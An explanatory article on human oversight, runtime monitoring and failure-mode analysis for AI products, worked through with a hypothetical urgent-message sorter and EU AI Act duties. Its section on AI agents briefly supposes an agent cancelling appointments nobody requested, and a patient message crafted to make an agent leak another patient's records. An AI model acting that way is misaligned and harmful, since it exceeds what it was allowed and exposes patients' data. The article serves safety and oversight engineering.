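# Human oversight, runtime monitoring and failure-mode analysis as duties of AI developers

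## What are the three practices, and where did they come from?

Human oversight, runtime monitoring and failure-mode analysis are engineering practices for limiting the harm that a product can do. All three are older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, supervise, overrule and stop an AI system while it is in use. Runtime monitoring means recording and checking what a system does in use, so that somebody notices faults and changes and acts on them. Failure-mode analysis means listing the ways a product can go wrong, with the causes and effects of each, preferably before release. Governments and expert bodies increasingly tell AI developers to do all three, but it is less clear how far developers have to comply.

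### An example: sorting urgent messages

This section illustrates the definitions with a hypothetical urgent-care service that receives 2,000 patient messages a day. A software company sells the service an AI tool that marks each message as urgent or routine, and staff answer those marked urgent first. Each day, 40 messages are truly urgent. The tool marks 200 as urgent, including 38 of those 40, and marks the other two urgent messages as routine.

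| Messages per day | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Marked routine | 2 | 1,798 | 1,800 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The tool catches 95% of the urgent messages, but only 19% of its flags are correct. It labels 1,836 of the 2,000 messages correctly, or 91.8%. This overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety, because a tool that marked every message routine would score 98% and miss all forty urgent patients. Of the 1,800 messages the tool marks routine, two are urgent, or one in 900, which adds up to about 730 missed messages a year.

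### How the practices fit together

A failure mode is a particular way in which a part, step or function can go wrong, such as an urgent message being marked routine. The effect of that failure is that a sick patient waits. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system item by item and record each failure mode with its causes, effects and priority. Much of the vocabulary comes from a military standard, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Two of its terms connect the analysis to monitoring and oversight. A "detection mechanism" is the means by which an operator or maintenance crew can discover the failure, so an engineer who identifies one is already specifying monitoring. A "compensating provision" is something an operator can do to cancel or soften the failure's effect, and working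 that out is part of specifying oversight.

Redesign comes before oversight and monitoring, which help with the failures it leaves behind. The Department wanted engineers to find catastrophic failures early and remove or reduce them by changing the design. It used the term "undetectable failure" for a failure when no method exists to make the operator aware of it. The two missed messages come close to this, because staff who work through the flagged messages have no reason to suspect the other 1,800 until somebody reads them or a patient complains. A competent analyst would find this problem before release and ask for a remedy, such as having a nurse read a sample of the messages marked routine.

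Information also has to flow from monitoring back to the failure-mode analysis, because the original list of failure modes is a set of predictions, and some of them will be wrong. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes safety engineering as a sequence in which engineers identify hazards, work out their impact, investigate causes, develop controls and then monitor the system. If patients begin to write in a language that the company never tested, the records may reveal a failure mode that nobody listed, or show that one the analysts thought rare is common. The analysts then have to revise the list, and perhaps the product.

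Oversight is the most confusing of the three terms because people easily mistake the presence of a human for it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions a person can hold. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the system decides by default and they can prevent, change or override the result. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. If a nurse had to confirm each of the 2,000 daily labels before it took effect, the nurse would be in the loop. If the labels took effect at once and a supervisor could change them, the supervisor would be on the loop.

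Neither position amounts to oversight by itself. Baum and Laux argue that a human overseer must be systematically prepared and able to consciously monitor operations and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the system's risks. The nurse who clicks "confirm" without reading is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux concede that "substantially" is hard to define, since there is no ground truth for what counts as safe enough.

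They also distinguish types of oversight by when the person acts. A supervisor who spots a wrong label and corrects it before it takes effect exercises immediate oversight. A supervisor who reviews the week's records and has the tool adjusted exercises delayed oversight, which can change only future labels. A manager can also act in advance, for instance by ruling that every message mentioning chest pain goes to a nurse regardless of how the tool labels it, and can revise the rule with experience. Delayed oversight depends on monitoring, which provides the records the supervisor reviews.

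### Origins

Safety engineering became a discipline around the Second World War, when, according to Rismani and colleagues, military operators recognised that losses and accidents often came from human factors and avoidable design flaws. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, traces FMEA to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of 1949. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a handbook from a US Defense Department information centre, instead credits NASA, and Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors differ on both the year and the inventor. The 1949 date is more plausible, since NASA was founded only in 1958. NASA did use the method in the Apollo programme, and CSIRO dates its arrival in the car industry, at Ford, to the mid-1970s.

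The history of failure-mode analysis explains some of the trouble AI developers have with it. The Department of Defense wrote its 1980 standard for equipment and excluded software. But the Reliability Analysis Center described a second approach, which starts from what each item is supposed to do rather than from a list of parts, and it counted software specifications among the documents an analyst would need. Sorting a message is a function, so an analyst can ask how it might fail without examining the model's internals.

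The Department also admitted that probably the greatest criticism of these analyses was that they had done little to improve designs, chiefly because engineers carried them out too late or in isolation from the design work. Fast product development makes this problem worse. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners in 2022 about the social and ethical risks of machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. They concluded that FMEA could give work on these risks a useful structure, but that it would be difficult to fit into a fast-moving industry.

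The study of oversight developed around machines that did part of their work alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators, with particular attention to "supervisory control" of partly autonomous systems. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, defined the term as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. By then, people were supervising power plants and modern aircraft this way. The experts said that engineers could design a good display or a good manual control but were still "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person oversees a computer. Industry and government were adopting such systems "whether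 or not the art and science of design are ready". The workshop also concluded that supervisory control takes the operator's hands off the machine but still depends on the operator's decisions and is vulnerable to errors in them.

Monitoring grew out of two earlier practices. The older is statistical quality control. *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, from a handbook by the US standards institute NIST, traces it to Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who issued a memorandum with a sketch of a control chart on 16 May 1924 and published a book in 1931. SAS's *Uses of Shewhart Charts* explains that every process varies naturally, that statisticians can express this variation as a pair of control limits, and that a result outside the limits signals a change in the process. The message-sorting tool flags 200 messages on an average day. If that number varied only by chance,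 the common rule of three standard deviations would put the limits at about 160 and 240, and a day with 300 flags would need an explanation.

A control chart can only track what is measured, and the daily count of flags does not include the two missed messages. Reports of them have to come from outside. The other ancestor, medical device surveillance, was meant to solve this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required firms since 13 December 1984 to notify it when they receive complaints of deaths, serious injuries or malfunctions associated with their devices, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*. The system worked badly at first. *Medical Devices* cites a 1986 study by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that found that less than one per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. More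 serious problems were less likely to be reported.

The 1984 regulation applied only to manufacturers and importers, although the people who saw devices fail worked in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to hospitals and other user facilities in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. Since November 1991 they have had to report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

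### Provider and deployer

Knowledge about AI products is split in the same way, and European law has names for the two sides. *Article 3*, the definitions page of the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, calls them the provider and the deployer. A provider is a person or organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the urgent-care service is the deployer. If the service commissioned the tool from a contractor and ran it under its own name, it would be both. Outside the European context, the company that makes the product is usually called the "developer".

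The company and the service each know and control things the other doesn't. The company knows how it built and tested the tool, and only the company can add a stop control or a log that the product lacks. The service knows its patients, decides who watches the tool and how much time they get, and learns first when a patient has waited too long. Baum and Laux point out that the two also work on different timescales. The provider's responsibility runs from the first release until the system is retired, and the deployer's rounds of setting up, using and inspecting the system take place within that period. If the provider stops following the system once it is sold, every deployer has to discover the same fault separately.

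### The period of voluntary principles

When public bodies first applied these ideas to AI, they mostly issued advice. For example, an independent expert group appointed by the European Commission in 2018 presented guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

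Human oversight comes first on the list, and the group accepted several forms of it, including people in the loop and on the loop. The Commission's summary contains no instruction to carry out a failure analysis or to monitor a product after release, but two of its requirements are related to these practices. Under robustness, the group asked for a fall-back plan in case of problems, which presupposes that someone has considered what could go wrong. Under accountability, it asked for systems that auditors can examine, which is difficult without records.

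The group also wrote a list of questions for checking a system against the requirements. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) notes that the questions were mainly for developers and deployers. Organisations tested the list from June to December 2019. The final version came out in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist for those "who want to implement the key requirements in practice".

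Developers could ignore the guidelines. FERMA, a federation of European risk managers' associations, welcomed them and observed that they were not legally binding but could shape later legislation. The EU AI Act followed in 2024 and requires effective human oversight of certain systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act.

### Four senses of "obligatory"

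People use the word "obligatory" for laws with penalties and for several weaker kinds of pressure that still go beyond a voluntary checklist. The clearest case is a statute, in which a legislature orders every developer of a certain kind of system to do something and an authority can punish those who do not.

An industry regulator's requirement, such as the FDA's reporting rule, applies only to firms in that industry. The FDA's rule also rests on a statute, so the difference is how far the duty extends and who writes the details. A company whose software counts as a medical device has to report malfunctions to the FDA, while one that sells similar software for sorting hotel complaints does not.

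Courts can create an expectation even where no rule mentions the practice. In a negligence suit, the court asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonable person or firm in its position would have taken. If a patient were harmed because the tool had marked an urgent message as routine, the patient's lawyers could argue that a reasonable company would have foreseen the error and looked for it. The court decides what care was required after the harm has happened, so a developer has to guess beforehand.

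The fourth source is the profession. Its expectations, set out for instance in a code of conduct, apply to the individual engineer more than to the company. Their force depends on whether the engineer belongs to the body that issued the code and on what penalties that body can impose on members who break it.

A court may expect a practice that no statute requires, and a regulator may demand monitoring without asking for a failure analysis. There are therefore twelve questions about whether AI developers must follow these practices, since each of the three has to be tested against all four senses of obligation.

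## How does a developer work out how an AI product can fail?

Failure-mode analysis has to come first because oversight and monitoring build on its results. The usual method is still FMEA, in which people who know different parts of the product fill in a long table together. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, recommends a team from several departments that starts from older analyses and records of failures in comparable products. For the message-sorting tool, the team would need at least an engineer who trained the model (the learned software at the core of the tool), the designer of the inbox, and a nurse.

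### Filling in the table

The team first lists the product's functions, meaning what it should do. If a function is described vaguely, the analysis will be vague too. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) cites a working rule that engineers measure a failure mode in the same unit as the function. For example, "flag at least 95% of urgent messages within a minute of arrival" gives the team something to measure, while "sort messages accurately" does not.

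For each function, the team then asks how it could go wrong. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook, published jointly by the American and German trade bodies AIAG and VDA, lists seven prompts: a function can be absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or late. Campean and colleagues argue that "degraded" and "excessive" do not suit a function whose output is a category, since a degraded label is just a wrong label, and they add an eighth prompt for a function that happens too early. They are right about a single label, but the share of urgent messages that the tool catches can decline over a year, and a team that had crossed out "degraded" might not consider this.

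The analyst next identifies the causes and effects of each failure mode, and the existing controls. Barsalou points out that whether an event counts as a cause, a mode or an effect depends on where in the chain the analyst is looking. Here, a change in patients' wording is the cause, the extra missed messages are the failure mode, and the longer wait is the effect. Some controls prevent the cause from arising, and others detect the failure once it has happened.

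The team then gives each row three scores from 1 to 10. For severity, 10 means that the failure could endanger someone without warning, and 1 means that nobody would notice it. For occurrence, a high score means that the cause arises often. For detection, 10 means that the existing controls have little chance of catching the failure. (Rismani and colleagues print this scale in reverse, which would give higher totals to failures that are easier to catch.) Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which lies between 1 and 1,000. The team acts on the rows with the highest numbers and then scores them again.

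Here are three rows for the message-sorting tool, turned on their side to fit the page. The scores are illustrative.

| | Missed message | Changed wording | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Tool marks an urgent message as routine | Tool misses a growing share of urgent messages | Tool stops producing labels |
| Cause | Training data held few patients who play down their symptoms | Patients use words that were absent from the training data | Server fault |
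| Effect | A sick patient waits | More sick patients wait each day | All 40 urgent messages sit unmarked in the inbox |
| Existing control | Patient may phone | Company checks accuracy once a year | Staff may notice that the flags have stopped |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 5 × 9 | 10 × 3 × 8 | 10 × 3 × 3 |
| Risk priority number | 450 | 240 | 90 |
| Action | Flag messages at a lower level of suspicion; nurse reads a daily sample of routine messages | Check accuracy every month on recent messages | Inbox displays "not sorted"; staff read everything in order of arrival |
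| New scores | 10 × 3 × 7 | 10 × 3 × 4 | 6 × 3 × 1 |
| New risk priority number | 210 | 120 | 18 |

If the nurse samples a tenth of the routine messages, 180 of 1,800, they will find one of the two daily misses about once every five days. The company can use this to estimate how often the tool errs, but the sample rescues few patients, so the detection score only drops to 7. Flagging messages at a lower level of suspicion helps patients more but causes more false alarms. Severity stays at 10 in the first two columns because a missed message is as dangerous as before.

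Severity does fall in the outage column, because the action changes the effect itself. Staff know that the tool is down and stop relying on it. But the new score holds only if the clinic can find people to read ten times the usual number of messages, which the company does not control.

Severity scores also depend on whose harm the team considers. Many scales come from manufacturing and describe the customer's reaction. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a failure that the customer will probably not notice scores 1, and an inoperable product scores 7 or 8. The message sorter's customer is the clinic, and a missed message is the kind of failure that a clinic doesn't notice. A company that used this scale unchanged could give its most dangerous failure the lowest score.

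### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Suppose one failure could kill a patient but is rare and easy to catch, so it scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection. Another is a moderate nuisance that scores 4, 5 and 4. The products are 40 and 80, so a team that starts with the highest product deals with the nuisance first. The scores are only rankings, and a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a severity of 5 in any measurable sense, so the product has no clear meaning. It also hides differences between failures, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 distinct products.

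Engineers have long known about this. AIAG (2008) suggested in its FMEA manual that teams should not use the risk priority number as their main measure of risk. According to Quality Digest (2020), older practice already put any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 in a "legal zone" that required attention whatever its risk priority number. Under that rule, the lethal failure that scored 40 would require attention.

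The 2019 handbook replaced the multiplication with a lookup table that gives an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares scores of 10, 6 and 2, in that order, with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Both multiply to 120, but the first combination is a high priority and the second a low one. When the priority is high, the team must make an improvement or write down a strong justification for not making one. SAE International (2021), which sets engineering standards for vehicles, added the method to its own FMEA standard.

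Severity alone does not determine priority. A failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1 is a low priority however hard it is to detect. The table can also show that a failure needs more work even after its risk priority number has fallen sharply. The actions in the first column of the worked example cut that number from 450 to 210, but the new scores of 10, 3 and 7 still give a high priority.

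Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to test whether the new table would also save work. The number of required actions was the same as under a rule of acting whenever the scores multiplied to 100 or more if teams acted on high and medium priorities, and lower if they acted only on high ones. This is weak evidence about real workloads because the scores were simulated, but it suggests that teams can put severity first without being overloaded with extra tasks.

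### What changes when software learns from data

When the tool marks an urgent message as routine, every component is working just as it does on any other message. The fault arose during training, perhaps months earlier, and appears only when a certain kind of message arrives.

This makes the occurrence score unstable. If a flu outbreak doubled the number of urgent messages to 80 and the tool still missed 5% of them, it would miss four a day instead of two, and the share of urgent messages in the routine pile would rise from one in 900 to about one in 440. The average can also hide groups with much higher miss rates. A model trained on few messages from people writing in a second language may miss far more than 5% of their urgent messages, and it will keep making the same mistake. A careful team would therefore give such groups their own rows.

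The team also can't analyse a model part by part, as it would a pump. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a model's functions are "often embedded in some distributed representation", with no boundaries between them for an analyst to follow. Analysts can instead examine how the company made the model. Car makers already use a similar method, process FMEA, to examine a production line step by step. In 2025, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles.

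Schmitt and colleagues divide development into eleven steps: requesting, collecting, loading, validating and preprocessing data; training, tuning and analysing the model; deploying and validating it; and studying feedback from its use. Their template lists typical failures and known remedies for each step, and a team can adapt it. For example, the data request may be incomplete, and the remedy is to define the problem more clearly and consult experts in the field. Data may arrive so late that the seasons have changed. At deployment, the company may have no way to return to the previous version. A model that continues learning in use may learn something wrong that nobody has tested, and their remedy is to switch off continued learning.

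The team can use this method to trace the missed message to its cause. If the training data held few patients who play down their symptoms, the failure began in one of the first two steps, and a nurse who had read the data request might have noticed the gap. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning specialists already know most of the remedies but tend to use them when a system performs poorly, rather than going through them in advance.

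A developer using the template needs to read it critically, because some of its remedies don't fit their failures well. Its remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm is to optimise the algorithm's settings, and its remedy for inadequate feature engineering (the choice of which properties of the data the model uses) is to keep good records. It also lists deployment before validation, which is the wrong order for anything that can hurt people. Schmitt and colleagues leave a demonstration on a real project to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the template helps a team find failures it would otherwise have missed.

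### Failures in which every part works

FMEA takes one row at a time, and Barsalou criticises it for neglecting failures that need several events to coincide. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts instead start by deciding which losses they want to prevent and who would suffer them. They then draw the whole system, including people, as a set of control loops in which a controller sends instructions to something and gets feedback from it. For each instruction, they ask how it could be unsafe, for example because it is missing, wrong or badly timed. Finally, they work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe instruction.

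With the message sorter, for example, only 19% of flags are correct, and the nurses complain. Their supervisor raises the threshold for flagging a message. False alarms fall and a larger share of flags is correct, which pleases everyone, but the tool now misses more urgent messages. The supervisor doesn't find out because nobody reads the messages sorted as routine. This happens even though the tool, the nurses and the supervisor have all done their jobs. An analyst who had drawn the feedback loop would have noticed that it gave the supervisor no information about missed messages.

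STPA does not score likelihood, so the team does not have to invent numbers, but it also does not get a ranking. A company with forty scenarios and time for ten needs another way to choose. STPA and FMEA work reasonably well together, with STPA finding the interactions and FMEA going through individual functions. Schmitt and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper by Murphy that applied STPA to a chatbot, so the method can be used on conversational systems.

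Interactions matter even more for AI agents, which take actions themselves to carry out multi-step tasks. If the company let its tool answer routine messages and book appointments, the handbook's prompts would already give the developer several failure modes. The agent might fail to book an appointment, book the same patient twice, cancel an appointment that nobody asked it to cancel, or send a reassuring reply before a nurse has seen the message. Attackers will cause some failures. Campean and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues that separates intentional failures of machine learning from unintentional ones. An agent that reads messages from strangers is exposed to both kinds, since a message can contain text written to make the agent disclose another patient's records.

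Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time. A table that rates each step in its own row would show ten rare failures, but not the roughly 10% chance that at least one of them occurs.

For this reason, an analysis of an agent should list every action it can take and specify whether a person must approve each one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the line between actions that need approval and those that don't the "automation boundary". It argues that European risk management rules require providers to consider this boundary, because a system's level of autonomy is one of the characteristics that determine its risks. In the example, the company might let the agent book appointments by itself but require a person to approve cancellations.

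### What practitioners thought of the two methods

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies: eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and only two engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The participants then discussed how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed before.

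Several participants said that the ordered steps of FMEA would improve the brainstorming they already did, and that it would help most early in development. STPA appealed to participants because it begins with the people affected and what they stand to lose. Participants could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes, but they doubted they could ever list them all.

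Participants had more trouble with the scores. One research scientist said of future harms, "So you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". Participants also wondered how either method could work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. That objection applies strongly to a company that sells only the model, but less to one that builds a message sorter on top of it, because the sorter has a purpose, a setting and a known group of users.

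Most of the other obstacles were organizational. Product teams earn credit for launches, and the people who assess risks often can't make those teams change anything. It was sometimes unclear whether the research team or the product team had to check a dataset that both used. One product manager said the two processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person. STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA, since many participants had used something like FMEA before and wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it.

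These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and nobody in the study carried out an analysis. The study is good evidence about what would get in the way of using these methods, but it can't settle whether either one finds more failures than an unstructured discussion would. In an earlier study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

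### What European law asks for

Such incentives are one reason to make the analysis a legal duty. *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, meaning one in the categories that carry the Act's strictest product requirements. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must evaluate the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, along with any risks found in data collected after sale, and adopt measures to address them. The provider must continue this work for as long as the system exists.

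Article 9 does not specify a method, so it requires neither FMEA nor STPA. An FMEA would be a sensible way to do part of the work, but it would probably not be enough by itself, because the duty extends to misuse and to fundamental rights, and a product can violate somebody's rights while working exactly as designed. Technical documents come closer to prescribing a method. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the international report ISO TR 5469 lists FMEA "at the process level" among its techniques but gives little guidance on it. Barsalou notes that the car industry requires FMEA.

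The article is more specific about what the provider must do with its findings. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate and give deployers information and, if they need it, training. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably affect through design, development or technical information. A shortage of nurses at the clinic probably falls outside this limit, but the company could state in its instructions how many nurses the tool requires. The provider must also test the system before release, against measures and probability thresholds it has already set. In the example, the company would have to commit to the 95% figure before it saw the results.

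Some risk remains after all this. Article 9 requires this residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but does not define "acceptable". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for providers of hiring software, and simply asks them how they define the term.

Europe's standards bodies are trying to supply a procedure through CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard (prEN 18228) meant to support Article 9 of the EU AI Act. The original proposal, hosted by the British standards body BSI, was for a standard that would mirror the article and fill the gaps left by existing international standards. In the meantime, assessors have to rely on general risk management standards, as *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) does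 for its Article 9 checks.

Under the draft, the provider traces how a hazard leads to harm through a "risk scenario" and a "hazardous situation". For the message sorter, the hazard could be that the tool can mislabel a message. In the scenario, a patient describes a stroke in unusual words and the tool marks the message as routine. The hazardous situation is that the patient is at home without treatment, and the harm is lasting disability. The provider estimates the risk, compares it with criteria for acceptable risk, applies control measures in an order of preference and verifies them. It then evaluates the residual risk, first for each hazard and then overall, and collects information after release to check its conclusions.

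A company that has already completed an FMEA can't just hand over its scores. The draft gives risk two components, the probability of harm and its severity, while the risk priority number includes a third. Barsalou makes a related point about action priority, which ranks what a team should work on first and doesn't measure how large the risk is. The company therefore has to restate its results as the probability and severity of harm. If one in a hundred of the roughly 730 patients whose urgent messages the tool misses each year came to serious harm, the risk would be about seven serious injuries a year. A clinic or a regulator can judge that figure in a way that nobody can judge a score of 450.

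Providers must also decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft requires them to set objective criteria that take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is defensible, since no single figure could suit both a hiring tool and a medical one, but it lets providers set the standard their own products must meet. If the message sorter's provider allows at most one urgent message per 1,000 in the routine pile, the tool fails, because its rate is one in 900. The same tool may well pass if the provider instead chooses another objective criterion, such as requiring that fewer urgent patients wait too long than when staff read messages in order of arrival.

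*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that older safety-critical industries have explicit methods for setting such levels and apply them to a specific use in a fairly stable setting. For the most capable general-purpose models, the paper describes thresholds that use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk, without stating how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Fundamental rights pose a different problem. The draft has an annex on them, which covers how to set criteria for acceptable interference, but there is no agreed unit in which a provider could weigh an unfair rejection of a job applicant against a late diagnosis.

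## What must a developer build so that people can oversee the product?

Redesign cannot remove every risk, so the developer needs people who can notice the remaining problems and act on them. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

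A provider can't avoid the article by pointing out that people already work with the system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave how to comply to later guidelines. Until those appear, engineers have the article, a draft standard and some national advice. Suppose the message sorter counts as high-risk.

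### Five abilities, turned into features

Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list describes what people must be able to do, so engineers have to work out which product features would make that possible.

Overseers must first be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. Before their first shift, the nurses should know that the tool misses 5% of urgent messages and that about four in five of its flags are false alarms. *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, the performance for particular groups of people. The inbox should also show the number of flags that day alongside the usual range, so that nurses can notice if the tool breaks down during a shift. The IT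 staff need a different screen. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, illustrates this in a non-binding guide with a smart insulin pump that shows dosing information to doctors in medical terms and to technicians in technical terms.

The second ability is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test its users. The message sorter's provider could add invented urgent messages to the pile marked routine. If a nurse who reads that pile catches 28 of 35 planted messages in a week, they are catching 80%, and the sorter has probably misfiled more real urgent messages than they report. The software would have to reveal each test as soon as the nurse responds, so that nobody tries to phone an invented patient. The article itself requires only that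 people remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. AESIA recommends plain language suited to the reader, and counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. For example, the inbox could show that the tool would have marked a message urgent if the patient had mentioned numbness. The label "no urgent signs found" is closer to what the tool has established than "routine", which sounds like a finding that the patient can wait. If the provider built the tool on another company's model, it may not know enough to explain the output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* warns that such gaps in information can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system.

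The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, treats disregarding, overriding and reversing as separate functions, according to the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN. Each needs different engineering. To disregard the labels, a nurse must be able to view the inbox in order of arrival. To override a label, the nurse needs a control that changes "routine" to "urgent", and permission to use it. Reversing is harder. If the service has already sent an automatic reply promising an answer within three days, the patient will still expect to wait that long after the label is corrected. The software needs a record of everything that followed from the label, so that someone can undo it.

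Finally, overseers must be able to intervene, or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure. Stopping must bring the system to a safe state, in which it causes no further harm. For the message sorter, the "not sorted" display planned for outages would work, but only if the clinic has enough people to read the messages, since 2,000 messages take 16 hours and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. Stopping an insulin pump outright can endanger the patient, so its safe state might be a fixed backup dose.

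*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have operating limits that it cannot override itself, and that it should help overseers decide whether, when and how to step in. The first point is a reason to put the stop control in ordinary software outside the model. The second calls for giving overseers useful information as well as a stop button. For example, a notice that flags have halved since noon gives the nurse a reason to press the button.

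### Who carries out the measures?

Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. In the example, the "not sorted" display and the relabelling control belong in the product, because the clinic can't add them. Reading a sample of routine messages is a job for the clinic, which employs the nurses.

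This choice tempts providers to add a sentence to the manual instead of building a feature, because the sentence costs less. The company could write that "a qualified nurse must review all outputs" and blame the clinic for whatever goes wrong. The draft standard has clauses on when providers may leave measures to deployers and on "limitations on residual risk", so its drafters seem to have considered this problem.

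The arrangement also fails if deployers can ignore the oversight measures the provider specifies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". In their view, the general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. They interpret the separate duty to monitor the system as a duty to observe it passively and suspend it when risks arise.

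*Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, suggests otherwise. Its first paragraph requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14, so a clinic that skips the oversight measures is not following the instructions. At this point in their argument, Gardhouse and colleagues cite only the first paragraph of Article 13, which does not mention oversight measures.

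Two more passages support this reading. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording would be odd if implementing them were optional. *Recital 91* refers to the people whom deployers assign "to implement the instructions for use and human oversight". AESIA's guide says that the provider supplies the measures and "the deployer must implement them". *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, divides the work similarly. Providers build the oversight tools, and deployers follow the instructions, assign competent people and support them.

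So the claim is too strong, though the worry behind it is reasonable. The deployer's duty is only as precise as the instructions. An instruction to "ensure appropriate human review" commits the clinic to very little, whereas an inspector can check whether "a nurse reads a random tenth of routine messages each day". The clinic also controls its own staffing, so the provider can't set its rota. Courts won't rule on this for some time, because these duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

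### Approving every decision, or supervising

Baum and Laux argue that a person's role changes in kind between being in the loop, where every label waits for confirmation, and being on the loop, where the person has the power to change labels. An influential scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. If the nurse is called away, labels that need approval wait until the nurse returns, while labels that are only supervised all go through.

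The engineer therefore has to decide whether delay or error is worse, and the answer can differ within one product. A wrong "urgent" label wastes a little of a nurse's time, so "urgent" labels can take effect at once. A wrong "routine" label could harm a patient's health, which is a reason to require human approval, but someone would then have to review 1,800 of those labels a day.

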